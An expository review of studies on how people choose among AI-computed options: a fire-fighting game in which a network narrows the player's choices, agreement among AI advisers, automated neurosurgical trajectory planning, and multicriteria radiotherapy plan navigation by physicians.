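A designer who uses an imperfect AI to restrict people's choices needs a way to decide how much to restrict them. Straitouri, Tsirtsis and colleagues (2025) decided this by experiment in *Narrowing Action Choices with AI Improves Human Sequential Decisions*. They recruited 1,600 people online to play a game in which a forest fire spreads across a grid of 100 tiles. At each step, the player puts out one burning tile, and the fire then spreads partly by chance. This is a sequential task, because each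 choice changes the situation for later choices.

A neural network trained on the game gives every burning tile a score. The program rescales the scores so that the best tile has 1 and the worst has 0, and the player can select only tiles whose scores are within a margin, *ε*, of the best. The other burning tiles appear faded. If five burning tiles have scores of 1.00, 0.93, 0.88, 0.40 and 0 (invented figures), an *ε* of 0.10 lets the player choose between the first two. With *ε* at 0, only the best tile is available, so the network alone determines the choice, and with *ε* at 1 the player can select any burning tile.

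The number of open tiles changes from step to step even though the margin doesn't. If the second tile had scored 0.60, the player would have had just one option. People therefore get a choice only where the network's scores are close. The display also doesn't show which open tile scored highest, so its rank can't draw people to it.

Before comparing the scores, the program adds a small random bonus to all of them except the best. In the example, the third tile needs a bonus of 0.02 to get in, which would happen about one time in 22 at the setting used in the study. Without the bonus, the set would jump from two tiles to three the moment *ε* reached 0.12. With it, the odds shift gradually, and Straitouri and colleagues prove that a player's average result must then change gradually too. Games played at one margin therefore carry information about nearby margins, and a search needn't try every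 value:

1. Divide the range from 0 to 1 into two halves, and have people play a number of games at the midpoint of each.
2. Discard any interval whose average result is too far below the best one.
3. Cut the remaining intervals in half and repeat, with more games at each midpoint.

This amounts to maximising the product of listed and picked without measuring the two separately. The best margin was around 0.10. At the best setting, players using the system earned an average reward 29.65% higher than players with a free choice and 2.31% higher than the network alone. The reward is minus the number of tiles that catch fire, so the percentages are presumably reductions in burnt tiles. If so, where players with a free choice lose 100 tiles over several games, the network alone would lose about 72 and players using the system about 70.

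Nearly all of the improvement over unaided people thus came from the machine. The last two tiles are still interesting, because people who were much worse than the network did slightly better than it when they could choose only among its top candidates, a statistically significant difference (p = 0.01). This benefit may be somewhat overstated, since the researchers picked the best margin using the same games on which they measured its benefit, but several other margins also beat the network.

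In principle, a tuned system can't do worse on average than either the person or the machine, because both extremes are among the settings the search considers. But finding the best setting takes a great many scored attempts. The researchers collected 16,000 games and tested the search on those records, with a budget of 30,000 plays in one published run. That many attempts are feasible for a game that ends in minutes, but a hospital where each attempt is an operation would have to tune the margin on simulated or past cases.

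The game also favored the method because the network received the same grid that the player saw. Straitouri and colleagues motivate their work with experts who have information that the program lacks, such as a doctor who has talked to the patient. Such information could make the person's contribution much larger than 2%, but it could also make the restriction dangerous. A surgeon who knows about the opening from an earlier operation needs path D. A strict system might have kept the surgeon from selecting it, whereas the pilots near San Antonio could refuse the computer's route.

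### Agreement among suggestions

Lists of computed plans often contain near-copies, which add reading but barely raise the chance that at least one plan is sound. If three plans each have an 80% chance of being sound and their faults are unrelated, the chance that at least one is sound is 99.2%. If they are the same surgical path shifted by a millimetre, the chance is still about 80%. An inferior plan can do further harm by changing how people choose between the others.

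Near-copies can also look like confirmation. When three of the top paths pass through the same small region of the brain, their agreement shows only that the program's scoring formula favours that region. Paths computed from one scan share its errors, just as routes computed from one forecast do.

The size of this mistake is easy to calculate for yes-or-no advice. Suppose each adviser is right 70% of the time, whichever answer is true. Three independent advisers all give the right answer with probability 0.343 and all give the wrong one with probability 0.027, so when they agree, they are right about 93% of the time. Three copies of one adviser always agree, so they are still right only 70% of the time.

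*More Isn't Always Better* (Tsuchiya and Baba, 2026) reports an experiment on how agreement among AI advisers affects people. The advice was on yes-or-no predictions, not a choice among plans. In the part that varied the number of advisers, 260 online participants each judged 50 cases of one kind: whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year, whether a defendant would reoffend within two years, or whether someone at a speed-dating event would want to meet a partner again. They gave an answer, read the predictions and reasons of one, three or five AI advisers, and then answered again. Every adviser was right in exactly 70% of the cases.

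Three advisers led to better final answers than one on two of the three tasks. Average accuracy rose from 70.6% to 73.7% on the income task, and median accuracy rose from 64% to 68% on the dating task. Five advisers were not significantly better than one on any task. Whether the advisers agreed affected people's behavior more than how many there were. The table covers panels of three, in cases where the participant had first disagreed with the majority.

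| Task | Panel | Wrong at first, switched to the right answer | Right at first, kept the right answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income | Unanimous | 90% | 21% |
| | Two to one | 46% | 60% |
| Reoffending | Unanimous | 54% | 42% |
| | Two to one | 31% | 75% |
| Dating | Unanimous | 59% | 32% |
| | Two to one | 37% | 65% |

On the income task, people gave up a correct answer about four times in five when a unanimous panel was wrong, but only two in five when one adviser dissented. But dissent also made people who had started with the wrong answer much less likely to correct it. The two effects largely offset each other, and accuracy in these disagreements was only slightly higher with unanimous panels. In panels of five, people still benefited from advice that split four to one, but their accuracy did not change significantly when it split three to two.

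Tsuchiya and Baba did not control when panels agreed, so the unanimous cases may have differed from the others in difficulty. The advisers also came from one family of models trained on the same 500 examples, so they probably shared some errors. Participants could not tell how independent the advisers were.

A surgeon looking at three similar paths has the same difficulty. The program could help by merging nearly identical paths into one entry and using the freed places for paths that really differ, as Brill and colleagues recommended. A second program working from a different scan would be a better check than more output from the first.

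## Neurosurgeons choosing among computed trajectories

To sample a brain tumour or place an electrode deep in the brain, a neurosurgeon drills a small hole in the skull and passes a thin, rigid instrument to the target along a straight line, called the trajectory. The systematic review *Automatic Path-Planning Techniques for Minimally Invasive Stereotactic Neurosurgical Procedures* (Monfaredi, Concepcion-Gonzalez and colleagues, 2024) describes planning as still mostly manual. The surgeon studies the scans and marks a target and an entry point. Once the target is settled, the surgeon has only to choose where to enter.

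The path has to miss the blood vessels, the fluid-filled ventricles, and the areas that control movement, speech and sensation. For a biopsy, it should also be short and cross the skull at a right angle, according to *Computer-Assisted Versus Manual Planning for Stereotactic Brain Biopsy* (Marcus, Vakharia and colleagues, 2019). Deep brain stimulation, which treats Parkinson's disease and other disorders, has targets only a few millimetres long. *Automatic computation of electrode trajectories for Deep Brain Stimulation* (Essert, Haegelen and colleagues, 2011) reports that planning it can take an hour and a half at some hospitals, with half of that time spent on the electrode's direction. Stereo-EEG, which is used to find where epileptic seizures begin, typically needs 8 to 14 electrodes in one patient. Bleeding is the greatest danger. A meta-analysis of stereo-EEG cited in *The Effect of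 Vascular Segmentation Methods on Stereotactic Trajectory Planning* (2019) found complications in about one patient in 29.

### From scans to candidate paths

Essert, Haegelen and colleagues first interviewed two neurosurgeons, one who had done about 100 of these operations and one who had done about 200. They sorted the surgeons' rules into requirements and preferences, and averaged the weights the two gave each preference. Their program works in four steps.

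1. Label the structures in the scans, which is called segmentation, and build three-dimensional models of the target, the ventricles and the sulci (the grooves in the brain's surface). Scans without contrast dye often fail to show vessels, but most vessels lie in the sulci, so the program avoids the sulci instead.
2. Discard every entry point whose path would be longer than 90 mm or would cross a ventricle or a sulcus.
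3. Score the remaining paths with a weighted sum. A good path is short, stays far from risky structures, runs along the target's long axis and ends near its centre.
4. Return the path with the best score.

Other planners return several paths, or colour the scalp by risk and let the surgeon pick a point. One planner for deep brain stimulation groups its best paths into a few patches of the brain's surface and shows the surgeon those patches instead of a list of nearly identical paths. Grouping does not correct mistakes made in the first step, which affect every candidate path.

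### A yardstick that favours the planner

In *The role of automatic computer-aided surgical trajectory planning*, Trope, Shamir and colleagues (2015) had five neurosurgeons plan a path for each of eight past patients, to a target that an experienced colleague had chosen. Each surgeon planned every case in three ways, for a total of 120 paths. The first was the conventional method. The second overlaid vessels, nerve tracts and functional areas on the scans. In the third, a program computed the three paths with the lowest expected risk.

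Expected risk scores improved by 76%, and the average distance to nearby vessels rose from 0.6 mm to 2.2 mm. The surgeons changed the initial path in 85% of cases because of its risk score and its distance from vessels. That figure shows how strongly the numbers influenced the surgeons, not how often they departed from the computed paths. A high rate of revision is good only if the score is a reliable guide to risk.

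The 76% is weaker evidence than it looks, because the researchers measured success by the same risk score the program used to choose which paths to offer. If the search works properly, no surgeon can find a path with a lower score than the program's first choice, and choosing any other path counts as worse, whatever the reason. In the invented example of five paths, with *w* = 1, path E scores 58 and path C scores 61, so a surgeon who takes C for its extra 2 mm of clearance would count as having planned worse.

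In the same kind of test, Essert, Haegelen and colleagues recomputed the paths of 30 electrodes from 18 patients. The computed paths satisfied the planner's own constraints better than the surgeons' paths did, and differed from them by about 6 degrees on average. De Momi, Caborni and colleagues (2014), in *Multi-trajectories automatic planner for StereoElectroEncephaloGraphy (SEEG)*, warn that such comparisons can be biased because a hand-drawn path may reflect considerations that the planner leaves out.

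Distance in millimetres is easier to interpret than a risk score, although it usually feeds into the score too. Shamir, Joskowicz and colleagues (2012), in *Reduced risk trajectory planning in image-guided keyhole neurosurgery*, found that on paths longer than 30 mm their method kept 2.6 mm farther from vessels than manual planning did. The extra distance can matter because electrodes don't land exactly where planned. At the Milan hospital where De Momi and colleagues worked, the median placement error was 0.78 mm at the brain's surface. A planned margin of 0.6 mm, the starting figure in Trope and colleagues' study, is smaller than that error, while a margin of 2.2 mm is nearly three times as large. This comparison is rough because the hospitals and equipment differ, but it is a better argument for the computed paths than the 76%.

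A score can also be a poor measure of what it is named after. EpiNav, a stereo-EEG planner developed in London, samples 128 evenly spaced points along a path and measures the distance from each to the nearest vessel. *Computer-assisted stereoelectroencephalography planning* (Dasgupta, Elliott and colleagues, 2025) gives the formula. If every point is at least 3 mm from the nearest vessel, the score lies between 0 and 1 and falls as the average distance grows. If any point is closer than 3 mm, the score is 1 plus the average shortfall, where a point's shortfall is how far it falls short of 3 mm, as a fraction of 3 mm.

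Because the score is an average, a path that goes through a vessel can score better than one that touches none. A path that stays exactly 2 mm from the nearest vessel scores 1.33, because every point falls a third short of the 3 mm margin. A 54 mm path that goes straight through one thin vessel at a right angle, and is otherwise at least 3 mm clear, gets a better score of roughly 1.06, because only about 15 of its 128 points fall short. A planner that forbids contact with vessels would never propose the second path, but a researcher who compares average scores could still rank it above the first.

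Dasgupta and colleagues compared new computer-assisted plans with the electrodes that surgeons had implanted in the same patients. The mean risk score was lower for the new plans (1.01 versus 1.06, p = 0.017), and the minimum distance from a vessel was 0.2 mm greater, which was not significant. The ratio of grey to white matter along the electrodes was also lower (0.28 versus 0.36, p = 0.004), which is a drawback because surgeons want these electrodes to record from grey matter. Dasgupta and colleagues argue that where the grey matter lies is more important than how much there is, and that the operating surgeon adjusts the plan where needed. They may well be right, but a study that reported only the risk score would have missed the lower ratio.

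### Paths that a weighted sum misses

Path B in the invented example was Pareto-optimal, but no weighting would have ranked it first. In 2016, researchers in deep brain stimulation measured how common such paths are in real brains and examined whether a surgeon would want them.

The study used 14 cases, one for each side of the brain in seven patients with Parkinson's disease. In each case, candidate entry points lay about a millimetre apart across the permitted area, which gave 2,320 points on average. The three objectives were closeness to a standard direction, distance from the sulci and distance from the ventricles. One method tried 20,000 combinations of weights for these objectives and kept every point that ranked first under at least one combination. The other compared the points in pairs and kept the Pareto-optimal ones.

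One experienced neurosurgeon planned all 14 cases by hand, then chose an entry point for each from the weighted-sum set, and then one from the Pareto set. At the end, the surgeon ranked the three paths for each case, with only randomly assigned colours to tell them apart.

| Method | Entry points offered (average) | Ranked first (of 14) | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| By hand | No fixed set | 2 | 155 s |
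| Weighted sums | 26 | 5 | 38 s |
| Pareto search | 190 | 6 | 42 s |

In the remaining case, the surgeon had picked the same point from both computed sets and ranked it first. The time for planning by hand includes choosing the target, so comparing the times overstates the advantage of the computed sets.

Every weighted-sum point was in the Pareto set, but the weighted sums missed 86% of that set. Even this comparison favored weighted sums, because a planner with one fixed set of weights would return only one of the 26 points.

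In the six cases where the Pareto choice came first, the surgeon's entry point was never among the weighted-sum points. In three of these cases, the nearest weighted-sum point was about 2 mm away or less, which might be close enough to substitute. In two others it was more than 4.8 mm away, and in the sixth it was more than 16 mm away, so no weighted-sum point lay in the region the surgeon preferred.

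In the five cases that went the other way, the path that the surgeon later ranked first had been on the screen during the Pareto round, because the Pareto set contained all the weighted-sum points, but the surgeon chose a different one. In terms of the sum in the previous section, the longer list was more likely to include the best path, but the surgeon was less likely to pick it. The researchers suspected that the display was to blame and suggested colouring the points by objective. The surgeon's taste may also have shifted a little between sessions, which would produce reversals with any display.

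Six wins against five is no evidence that the surgeon got better paths from the Pareto set. The experiment firmly supports the narrower claim that weighted sums leave out some paths an expert would choose. The researchers also point out that a computed entry point came first in 12 of the 14 cases. But two of the three paths in each ranking came from computed sets, so a random ranking would put one of them first in about nine cases, and in 12 or more about one time in ten.

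### Whose weights?

A planner that returns one path, or the best three, needs somebody to supply the weights. Essert, Haegelen and colleagues averaged two surgeons' weights. In the invented example, a surgeon with *w* = 1 wants path E and a surgeon with *w* = 9 wants path A. With the average, *w* = 5, the program returns C, which neither surgeon would have put first, though both might accept it.

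In *A surgeon specific automatic path planning algorithm for deep brain stimulation*, Liu, Dawant and colleagues (2012) asked two neurosurgeons to choose between their own path and a computed one without knowing which was which. The surgeons preferred the computed path in 10 of 40 cases (25%) and found it equivalent or otherwise acceptable in another 27, so it was acceptable in 93% of cases overall.

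The other experiment tested whether a single set of weights would work for four surgeons at three institutions. A majority of the surgeons accepted 95% of the 60 computed paths, and the average acceptance rate was 90%. This suggests that a second hospital could install a planner without starting again. It doesn't show that the surgeons have the same preferences, because Liu and colleagues found that surgeons accept many paths they would not have chosen.

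Surgeons may also agree because they favour paths close to a standard direction, which is a less reassuring reason. Essert, Fernandez-Vidal and colleagues (2015), in *Statistical study of parameters for deep brain stimulation automatic preoperative planning*, found the weights that would best reproduce 56 manual plans from two hospitals. The two hospitals showed similar patterns, and the strongest was this preference for a standard direction. Surgeons apparently looked for a way past the vessels and sulci near it.

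The planning software also starts from that standard direction. Essert, Fernandez-Vidal and colleagues suggest that manual planning software may bias surgeons by proposing it. Essert, Haegelen and colleagues had earlier written that the software's standard placement was rarely appropriate, so surgeons had to adjust it by trial and error. People who start from the same suggestion and adjust it until it is safe will tend to finish near it, and near one another. If this is what happened, the recovered weights partly reflect the software's default, and a new planner that uses them would reproduce the default as if it were surgical judgement. The 2016 experiment on Pareto search made closeness to the standard direction (30 degrees forward and 30 degrees to the side) one of its three objectives.

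Surgeons don't need to set weights if they pick directly from the Pareto set. Aghdasi (2017, *Computer-Aided Pre-operative Planning System for Skull Base Surgery*) built both kinds of system for operations on tumours at the base of the skull. One computes a single approach from the surgeon's weights, and the other offers a set of optimal approaches.

In epilepsy surgery, hospitals also differ in which routes they use, and adjusting a planner's weights doesn't easily capture that. Dasgupta, Chari and colleagues (2025), in *Refining computer-assisted SEEG planning with spatial priors*, built libraries of the entry and target zones that two London hospitals had used, one in 98 adults and the other in 61 children. Of the 39 pairs of zones they could compare, 31 overlapped by more than half. They then used each library to plan a difficult case, a ten-year-old with seizures from a deep region called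 the insula. With the children's library, the program could place two electrodes obliquely from behind. With the adult library, it found a workable plan but could place only one of the two that way, and it placed the other from the front. The case shows that a planner based on one hospital's past choices may never offer a route that another hospital considers ordinary, though one case can't show which plan was better.

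### Electrodes that must avoid one another

With a dozen electrodes in one brain, a good path for one can block the best path for another. De Momi and colleagues' first planner placed the electrodes one at a time, so the result depended on the order, and it found no permissible path for 2 of 26 electrodes. Their newer planner optimises all the electrodes together, but the number of combinations grows quickly with the number of electrodes. If each of ten electrodes has ten possible entry points and ten possible targets, there are 100 paths per electrode and 100¹⁰ arrangements of the whole set.

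The epileptologists first mark rough entry and target points. The program then discards any path that comes too close to a vessel (within 1.6 mm in the first 25 mm, or within 1 mm deeper down), meets the skull more than 40 degrees from the perpendicular, or comes within 3.3 mm of another electrode. It scores the remaining paths, with a weight of 0.8 on distance from vessels and 0.2 on the angle. The surgeon can accept some electrodes and reject others, and the program keeps the accepted ones and searches again for the rest. Re-solving under changed constraints in this way lets surgeons act on preferences they have never put into numbers.

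De Momi and colleagues tested both planners on three patients whose electrodes surgeons had already planned and implanted by hand. At least three months after the manual planning, the researchers ran the planners and showed four neurosurgeons all the paths under random labels. The neurosurgeons could discard a path as unacceptable, and the researchers also recorded which paths the neurosurgeons preferred.

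| | Drawn by hand | Computed one at a time | Computed together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surgeon discarded it, judging own patient | 7 of 26 | 2 of 24 | 2 of 26 |
| Surgeon discarded it, judging a colleague's patient | 19 of 78 | 8 of 72 | 11 of 78 |
| Surgeon preferred it, judging own patient | 7 of 26 | 9 of 24 | 10 of 26 |
| Surgeon preferred it, judging a colleague's patient | 30 of 78 | 39 of 72 | 22 of 78 |

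When surgeons didn't know which paths were theirs, they rejected 7 of the 26 they had drawn themselves. The researchers found no significant difference between the methods, so these results don't prove that the planners did better. But they do provide a baseline for judging any rejection rate. If surgeons reject about a quarter of their own paths, a planner whose paths they reject 14% of the time is not doing badly.

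The surgeons discarded computed paths mainly because the paths crossed too little grey matter, which wasn't among the planner's objectives, or hit vessels missing from the planner's map. The planner used a simplified vessel map, whereas the surgeons used the original angiogram, an X-ray image of the vessels, and could see what the simplification had removed. Their review worked as a safeguard there because they had better data than the planner and were looking for faults. The counts don't show how many of the vessels missing from the map the surgeons also overlooked.

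De Momi and colleagues say their planners planned better than the surgeons, but only on the parameters in the algorithm. A surgeon may knowingly pass closer to a vessel to get more recording contacts into the grey matter. The electrode's whole length is useful in this operation, unlike in a biopsy, where mainly the tip matters.

### How far surgeons agree

The four surgeons in Milan belonged to one hospital team, but they agreed no more than would be expected by chance on how well the manual paths avoided vessels at the brain's surface. *Automation Advances in Stereoelectroencephalography Planning* (2020) describes a similar spread in a study of 199 electrodes. Three neurosurgeons at one hospital, who didn't know how each path had been planned, preferred the automatic path in 50% to 73% of cases, depending on the surgeon.

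Surgeons from other hospitals are stricter. In *Computer-Assisted Planning for Stereoelectroencephalography (SEEG)*, Vakharia, Sparks and colleagues (2019) report that blinded outside surgeons judged only 70% of manually planned paths feasible, although surgeons had implanted electrodes along all of them without complications. Dasgupta and colleagues mention an earlier result in which outside surgeons accepted 62% of computed paths. Compared with the 70% for manual plans, that rate looks less like a failure of the planner.

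In the 2025 study by Dasgupta and colleagues, two experienced surgical fellows planned 159 electrodes twice with EpiNav, once in its standard form and once with a library of past paths. Five neurosurgeons from other centres considered 88.5% of the resulting paths implantable, with no difference between the versions. The study included no purely manual plans for comparison. Agreement among the neurosurgeons was again low, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.20 on the 58 paths that all five rated. An alpha of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means the agreement expected by chance.

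Alpha is low partly because the raters accepted most paths. If they accepted those 58 paths at the overall rate, two raters would agree on about 84% of them, compared with 80% by chance. So they usually gave the same verdict, but rarely agreed on which paths to reject. Majority approval is therefore a reasonable test for gross errors but a poor way to tell two decent planners apart.

Surgeons can accept a finished plan after changing much of what the program first produced. The fellows replanned by hand 45% of the paths from the standard version and 38% of those from the version with the library, a difference that could be due to chance. EpiNav produced its first proposal in minutes, and the fellows then took around an hour or more to reach a final plan.

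### Clinical practice and patient outcomes in 2025 and 2026

Some neurosurgeons use computed paths, but the practice is far from universal. The London adult hospital in Dasgupta and colleagues' study routinely uses the standard version of EpiNav. Elsewhere, some surgeons still choose paths by eye, even when a robot arm can hold the drill to them. *Clinical experiences and accuracy of stereoelectroencephalography using the robotic arm Cirq* (2025) describes eight patients whose surgeons planned in commercial software using rules of thumb, keeping electrodes more than 5 mm from vessels and sulci and, where possible, more than 10 mm apart. *Robotic Arm Alignment System for Electrode Implantation in Invasive Epilepsy Monitoring* (2026) also describes surgeons planning electrodes individually for each patient.

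The 5 mm rule may not be comparable with the average minimum distance from a vessel of 1.8 mm for the electrodes implanted in London, although the rule looks much safer. The London team maps vessels with a detailed angiogram, and the more vessels a scan shows, the closer the nearest one will be.

Newer research systems still plan paths using several objectives. *An Augmented Reality-Based Navigation System for Stereotactic Brain Biopsy* (2026) describes one that combines path length, entry angle and risk, and shows the planned path in the surgeon's view of the patient.

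None of the comparisons above measured what happened to patients. Trope, Shamir, Essert and their colleagues relied on scores and distances. Liu, De Momi, Dasgupta and their colleagues collected blinded judgements. These judgements and the ranking in the Pareto experiment are better measures, because a surgeon can object to something that the planner ignores, but they too assess only planned paths. *Multicenter validation of automated trajectories for selective laser amygdalohippocampectomy* (2019) covers 95 patients at three centres who had laser treatment for epilepsy. Blinded outside raters, who did not see the risk scores, consistently preferred the automatic paths. The paper left it to a future study to use such paths in surgery and find out whether patients did better.

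*Optimising trajectory planning for stereotactic brain tumour biopsy* (2023), a systematic review, found five comparisons of automated and manual planning. All five favoured automation but had a significant risk of bias. The review calls for checking the planners' predicted risks against real outcomes.

Such checks are hard to carry out because complications are rare. If computed paths halved the complication rate from one in every 29 patients, a trial would need about 1,300 patients in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. The London adult hospital treated 98 patients in about four years, so it would need more than a century to run the trial alone. Researchers could already run an easier test by comparing manual and computed paths on a second, more detailed vessel map that neither the surgeon nor the program had used for planning. The program would then lose the advantage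 of being tested on the map it had planned with, and the test would reveal paths that only looked safe on the first map.

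## Radiation oncologists choosing treatment plans

Radiotherapy aims beams of radiation at a tumour from several directions, so that the dose adds up where the beams cross. Doctors prescribe it to more than half of all cancer patients, according to *Autonomous radiotherapy planning via agentic orchestration* (2026). The beams also pass through healthy tissue, and organs differ in how much radiation they tolerate. *Multicriteria plan optimization in the hands of physicians* (Müller, Shih and colleagues, 2017) lists typical limits for a brain tumour with a prescribed dose of 60 gray (Gy, the unit of dose), including a maximum of 54 Gy in the centre of the brainstem. If the tumour lies against the brainstem, the dose can't drop fast enough to satisfy both figures, so either the edge of the tumour gets too little or the brainstem gets too much.

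The same conflict arises in prostate cancer. Planners mark a *target volume* that should receive the full dose. It includes a margin around the tissue they want to treat, in case the patient or the organ moves. The rectum lies directly behind the prostate and partly overlaps this volume. Sparing the rectum lowers the risk of pain and bleeding but can make the treatment less effective.

The radiation oncologist is responsible for the decision but usually doesn't make the plan. A planner, often a medical physicist or a specialist called a dosimetrist, works one out by trial and error and presents it for approval. *Variations in Head and Neck Treatment Plan Quality Assessment Among Radiation Oncologists* (Cagni, Botti and colleagues, 2021) reports that the oncologist generally sees one plan and sometimes two. By then, the planner has settled many of the compromises.

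### Sliders that blend plans

Multicriteria optimisation lets the oncologist settle the trade-offs between objectives. The software computes a database of Pareto-optimal plans, which the oncologist explores with one slider for each objective. Moving a slider improves its objective and immediately updates the picture of the dose in the patient's body. In the version that Müller and colleagues used, the software computes at least *n* + 1 and at most about 4*n* plans for *n* objectives. For nine objectives, that is between 10 and about 36 plans.

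The display can respond immediately because the software blends plans it already has. Suppose the database holds *k* plans, and plan *i* delivers a dose *dᵢ* to some point in the body. The software gives each plan a weight *λᵢ*, and the blended dose at that point is

*d* = *λ*₁*d*₁ + *λ*₂*d*₂ + … + *λₖdₖ*, where every *λᵢ* ≥ 0 and *λ*₁ + *λ*₂ + … + *λₖ* = 1.

Treatment plans can be blended by taking a weighted average of them because doses from separate beams add up. The weights can't be negative, since no beam can remove radiation. They sum to one so that if every plan gives the tumour an average of 60 Gy, the blend does too.

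In an invented example, plan P gives a prostate patient's rectum a mean dose of 30 Gy and the bladder 40 Gy, while plan Q gives them 40 Gy and 24 Gy. A blend of one quarter P and three quarters Q gives the rectum 0.25 × 30 + 0.75 × 40 = 37.5 Gy and the bladder 0.25 × 40 + 0.75 × 24 = 28 Gy. On a graph of the two mean doses, every blend lies on the straight line between P and Q. The front can't have a dent between them, so a weighted sum doesn't miss compromises the way it missed path B in the surgical example.

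A blend may fall slightly short of the Pareto front. A new search near that point might find a plan with 36 Gy to the rectum and 27 Gy to the bladder, which would dominate the blend. Adding plans to the database narrows this gap.

The mean dose in a blended plan is the weighted average of the mean doses in the original plans, but other measures don't combine this way. Suppose one plan gives the left half of an organ 70 Gy and the right half 55 Gy, and another plan does the reverse. An equal blend gives the whole organ 62.5 Gy. The maximum dose falls by 7.5 Gy, but the share of the organ receiving more than 60 Gy rises from half to all of it. Oncologists often judge plans by such volumes, so they have to look at the blended plan itself rather than average the figures for the original plans.

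Some tools offer separate plans instead of sliders. Aleman describes one in *Interactive visual guidance for automated stereotactic radiosurgery treatment planning*. It varies the planning settings to produce a diverse set of plans, much as Brill recommended for water systems. In three of four test cases, the set included plans that dominated the manual plan.

### From the screen to the treatment machine

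A treatment machine can't deliver the blended plan directly. It shapes each beam with a multileaf collimator, a set of movable metal leaves that block part of the radiation. In the blended plan, the intensity varies across each beam, and the software has to reproduce this pattern with a limited number of leaf positions. It then calculates the final dose, sometimes with a different method than it used during navigation. Both steps can change the dose.

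In *Comparative Study of Eclipse and RayStation Multi-Criteria Optimization-Based Prostate Radiotherapy Treatment Planning*, Wong, Leung and colleagues (2024) measured these changes in two commercial programs. For each of 25 patients, they picked five plans along the trade-off between target and rectum and converted them into deliverable ones. In Eclipse, conversion lowered the dose that 98% of the target received by an average of 0.89% and the median dose to the rectum by 2.49%. In RayStation, it raised the same target dose by 3.56% and lowered the median rectal dose by 1.96%.

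The RayStation result is odd, because no plan should beat a Pareto-optimal plan on both objectives at once. Either other organs received more dose or the figures on the navigation screen were only approximate. For one patient prescribed 76 Gy, the navigated plans gave 98% of the target at least 70.6 to 73.9 Gy, depending on the plan. An oncologist who tolerates a 5% shortfall, and so accepts no less than about 72.2 Gy, would have ruled some of them out. The deliverable versions reached 72.2 to 75.2 Gy, all roughly within the limit, so an oncologist who trusts the screen can reject a plan whose deliverable version gives the target enough dose.

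### Physicians at the sliders

Müller and colleagues gave the sliders to physicians at Massachusetts General Hospital who had treated the patients in the study, 12 with brain tumours and 10 whose prostates had been removed. The physicians saw the anonymised scans, the prescription and the history, but not the plan the patient had received, which a dosimetrist had made with a slightly different version of the same software. The new plans used the same beam directions, so the differences came mainly from how people had set up and settled the trade-offs. The research version the physicians used also blended plans already divided into leaf positions, which reduces the changes at the final step.

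Physicians took an average of 10 minutes to navigate to a prostate plan, using about nine sliders, and 16 minutes for a brain plan, using about 15. They got faster with practice, from 13 minutes to 7 for prostate plans and from 17 to 15 for brain plans. Müller and colleagues conclude that, compared with ordinary planning, the sliders took physicians no extra time for prostate cases and 30% less time for brain cases. But that calculation uses only the faster second half of the sessions, and the times for ordinary planning (7 minutes for prostate and 20 to 25 for brain) are estimates based largely on interviews with staff. Over all ten prostate cases, physicians took about three minutes longer on average with the sliders. Planners would save more time than physicians, up to an estimated 20 minutes on a prostate case and 55 on a brain case.

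Physicians and dosimetrists made different compromises. In the physicians' prostate plans, less of the rectum and bladder received 65 Gy or more (p = 0.009 and p = 0.003), but less of the target volume did too (p = 0.007). In the brain plans, the physicians tended towards higher doses to the tumour and accepted a higher maximum dose to the brainstem (p = 0.03). For one brain patient, the physician prioritised tumour coverage over a brainstem limit that was supposed to be fixed. Dosimetrists usually respect such limits, so a physician who only approves finished plans might never have seen that option.

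Two weeks later, the physicians compared their own plans with the dosimetrists' plans without knowing which was which. A second physician, who had not done any of the planning, also compared the prostate plans.

| Who judged | Preferred the physician's plan | Preferred the dosimetrist's plan | No preference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brain, the physician who had navigated | 3 | 6 | 3 |
| Prostate, the physician who had navigated | 2 | 6 | 2 |
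| Prostate, a second physician | 5 | 3 | 2 |

When the physicians had a preference, they chose the dosimetrist's plan over their own in 12 of 17 cases. Coin tosses would give a split at least that uneven about 14% of the time, so the result doesn't prove that the dosimetrists planned better. But it also doesn't support the assumption that experts get the plan they like best when they control the trade-offs themselves.

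Müller and colleagues suggest that the dosimetrists were experienced and knew what the physicians wanted. The physicians had little training with the sliders. The sliders may also have contributed, because they show one trade-off at a time. One physician remarked during a session, "that was a good deal". A series of good deals may not lead to the plan that looks best as a whole, just as the pilot who judged his route one leg at a time ended up on a route he later disliked. The study can't separate these explanations.

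For one brain patient, the physician would have preferred the average of the two plans to either one. A slider system can approximate that average by weighting the plans equally. The physicians' comments suggest that they understood the trade-offs better after navigating among plans, though the researchers didn't test this.

Müller and colleagues propose that a program trained on past plans could supply a starting point, which the physician would then adjust with a few sliders. This would save time, but oncologists might stay close to that starting point, just as neurosurgeons may stay close to the standard direction in their planning software.

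### Nine colleagues and 65 plans

The second prostate physician reversed the first one's verdict, so it matters how far we can rely on a single expert's preference. Cagni and colleagues studied this in one hospital department in Reggio Emilia, Italy, where all five oncologists and four physicists who worked on head-and-neck cancer scored the same 65 plans for 15 patients. Each patient had the plan used in treatment, an automated plan made to follow the department's priorities as well as possible, and one or three automated plans with randomly altered priorities. The observers didn't know how each plan had been made.

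The observers scored each plan from 1 to 7. A score of 1 or 2 meant that the plan was unacceptable, 3 to 5 that it was acceptable if further work couldn't improve it, and 6 or 7 that it was ready to use. The typical pair of observers gave the same score to 27.7% of the plans, compared with 14.3% if both had scored at random. The typical pair agreed on whether a plan was acceptable at all for 78.5% of the plans.

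Cagni and colleagues compare the second figure with 50%, the rate expected from coin tosses. This comparison makes the agreement look better than it was, because the typical observer rejected about 19% of the plans, and two people who each reject 19% at random will agree about 69% of the time. For 15 of the 65 plans, at least one observer would have used the plan unchanged while another found it unacceptable. Oncologists agreed with one another no more often than they agreed with physicists, despite the two groups' different training.

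Some of the disagreement arises because individual experts are inconsistent. One oncologist and one physicist scored all 65 plans again at least a month later. The physicist changed their verdict on whether a plan was acceptable for 2 plans, and the oncologist for 9. When choosing from five answers about what most needed improvement, the oncologist gave the same answer as before only 28% of the time. A program that always gives the same plan the same verdict can't match both rounds, so perfect agreement with such an expert is the wrong standard for it.

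Averaging the judgments of several people can separate better planning methods from worse ones. The nine observers together scored the best automated plans about 1.5 points higher than the plans with altered priorities, and they typically rejected 4% of the best plans and 27% of the altered ones. A claim that one plan is the best for a particular patient is much weaker, because it may depend on who judged the plans and when.

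In *Evaluation of deep learning‐based automated radiotherapy planning for early‐stage lung cancer* (2025), two oncologists compared automated and manual plans for 16 cases. One preferred the automated plan in ten cases and called one a tie, while the other preferred it in six. The overall result therefore depended on the oncologist, since only the first favored automated plans more often than manual ones. Both considered every automated plan acceptable.

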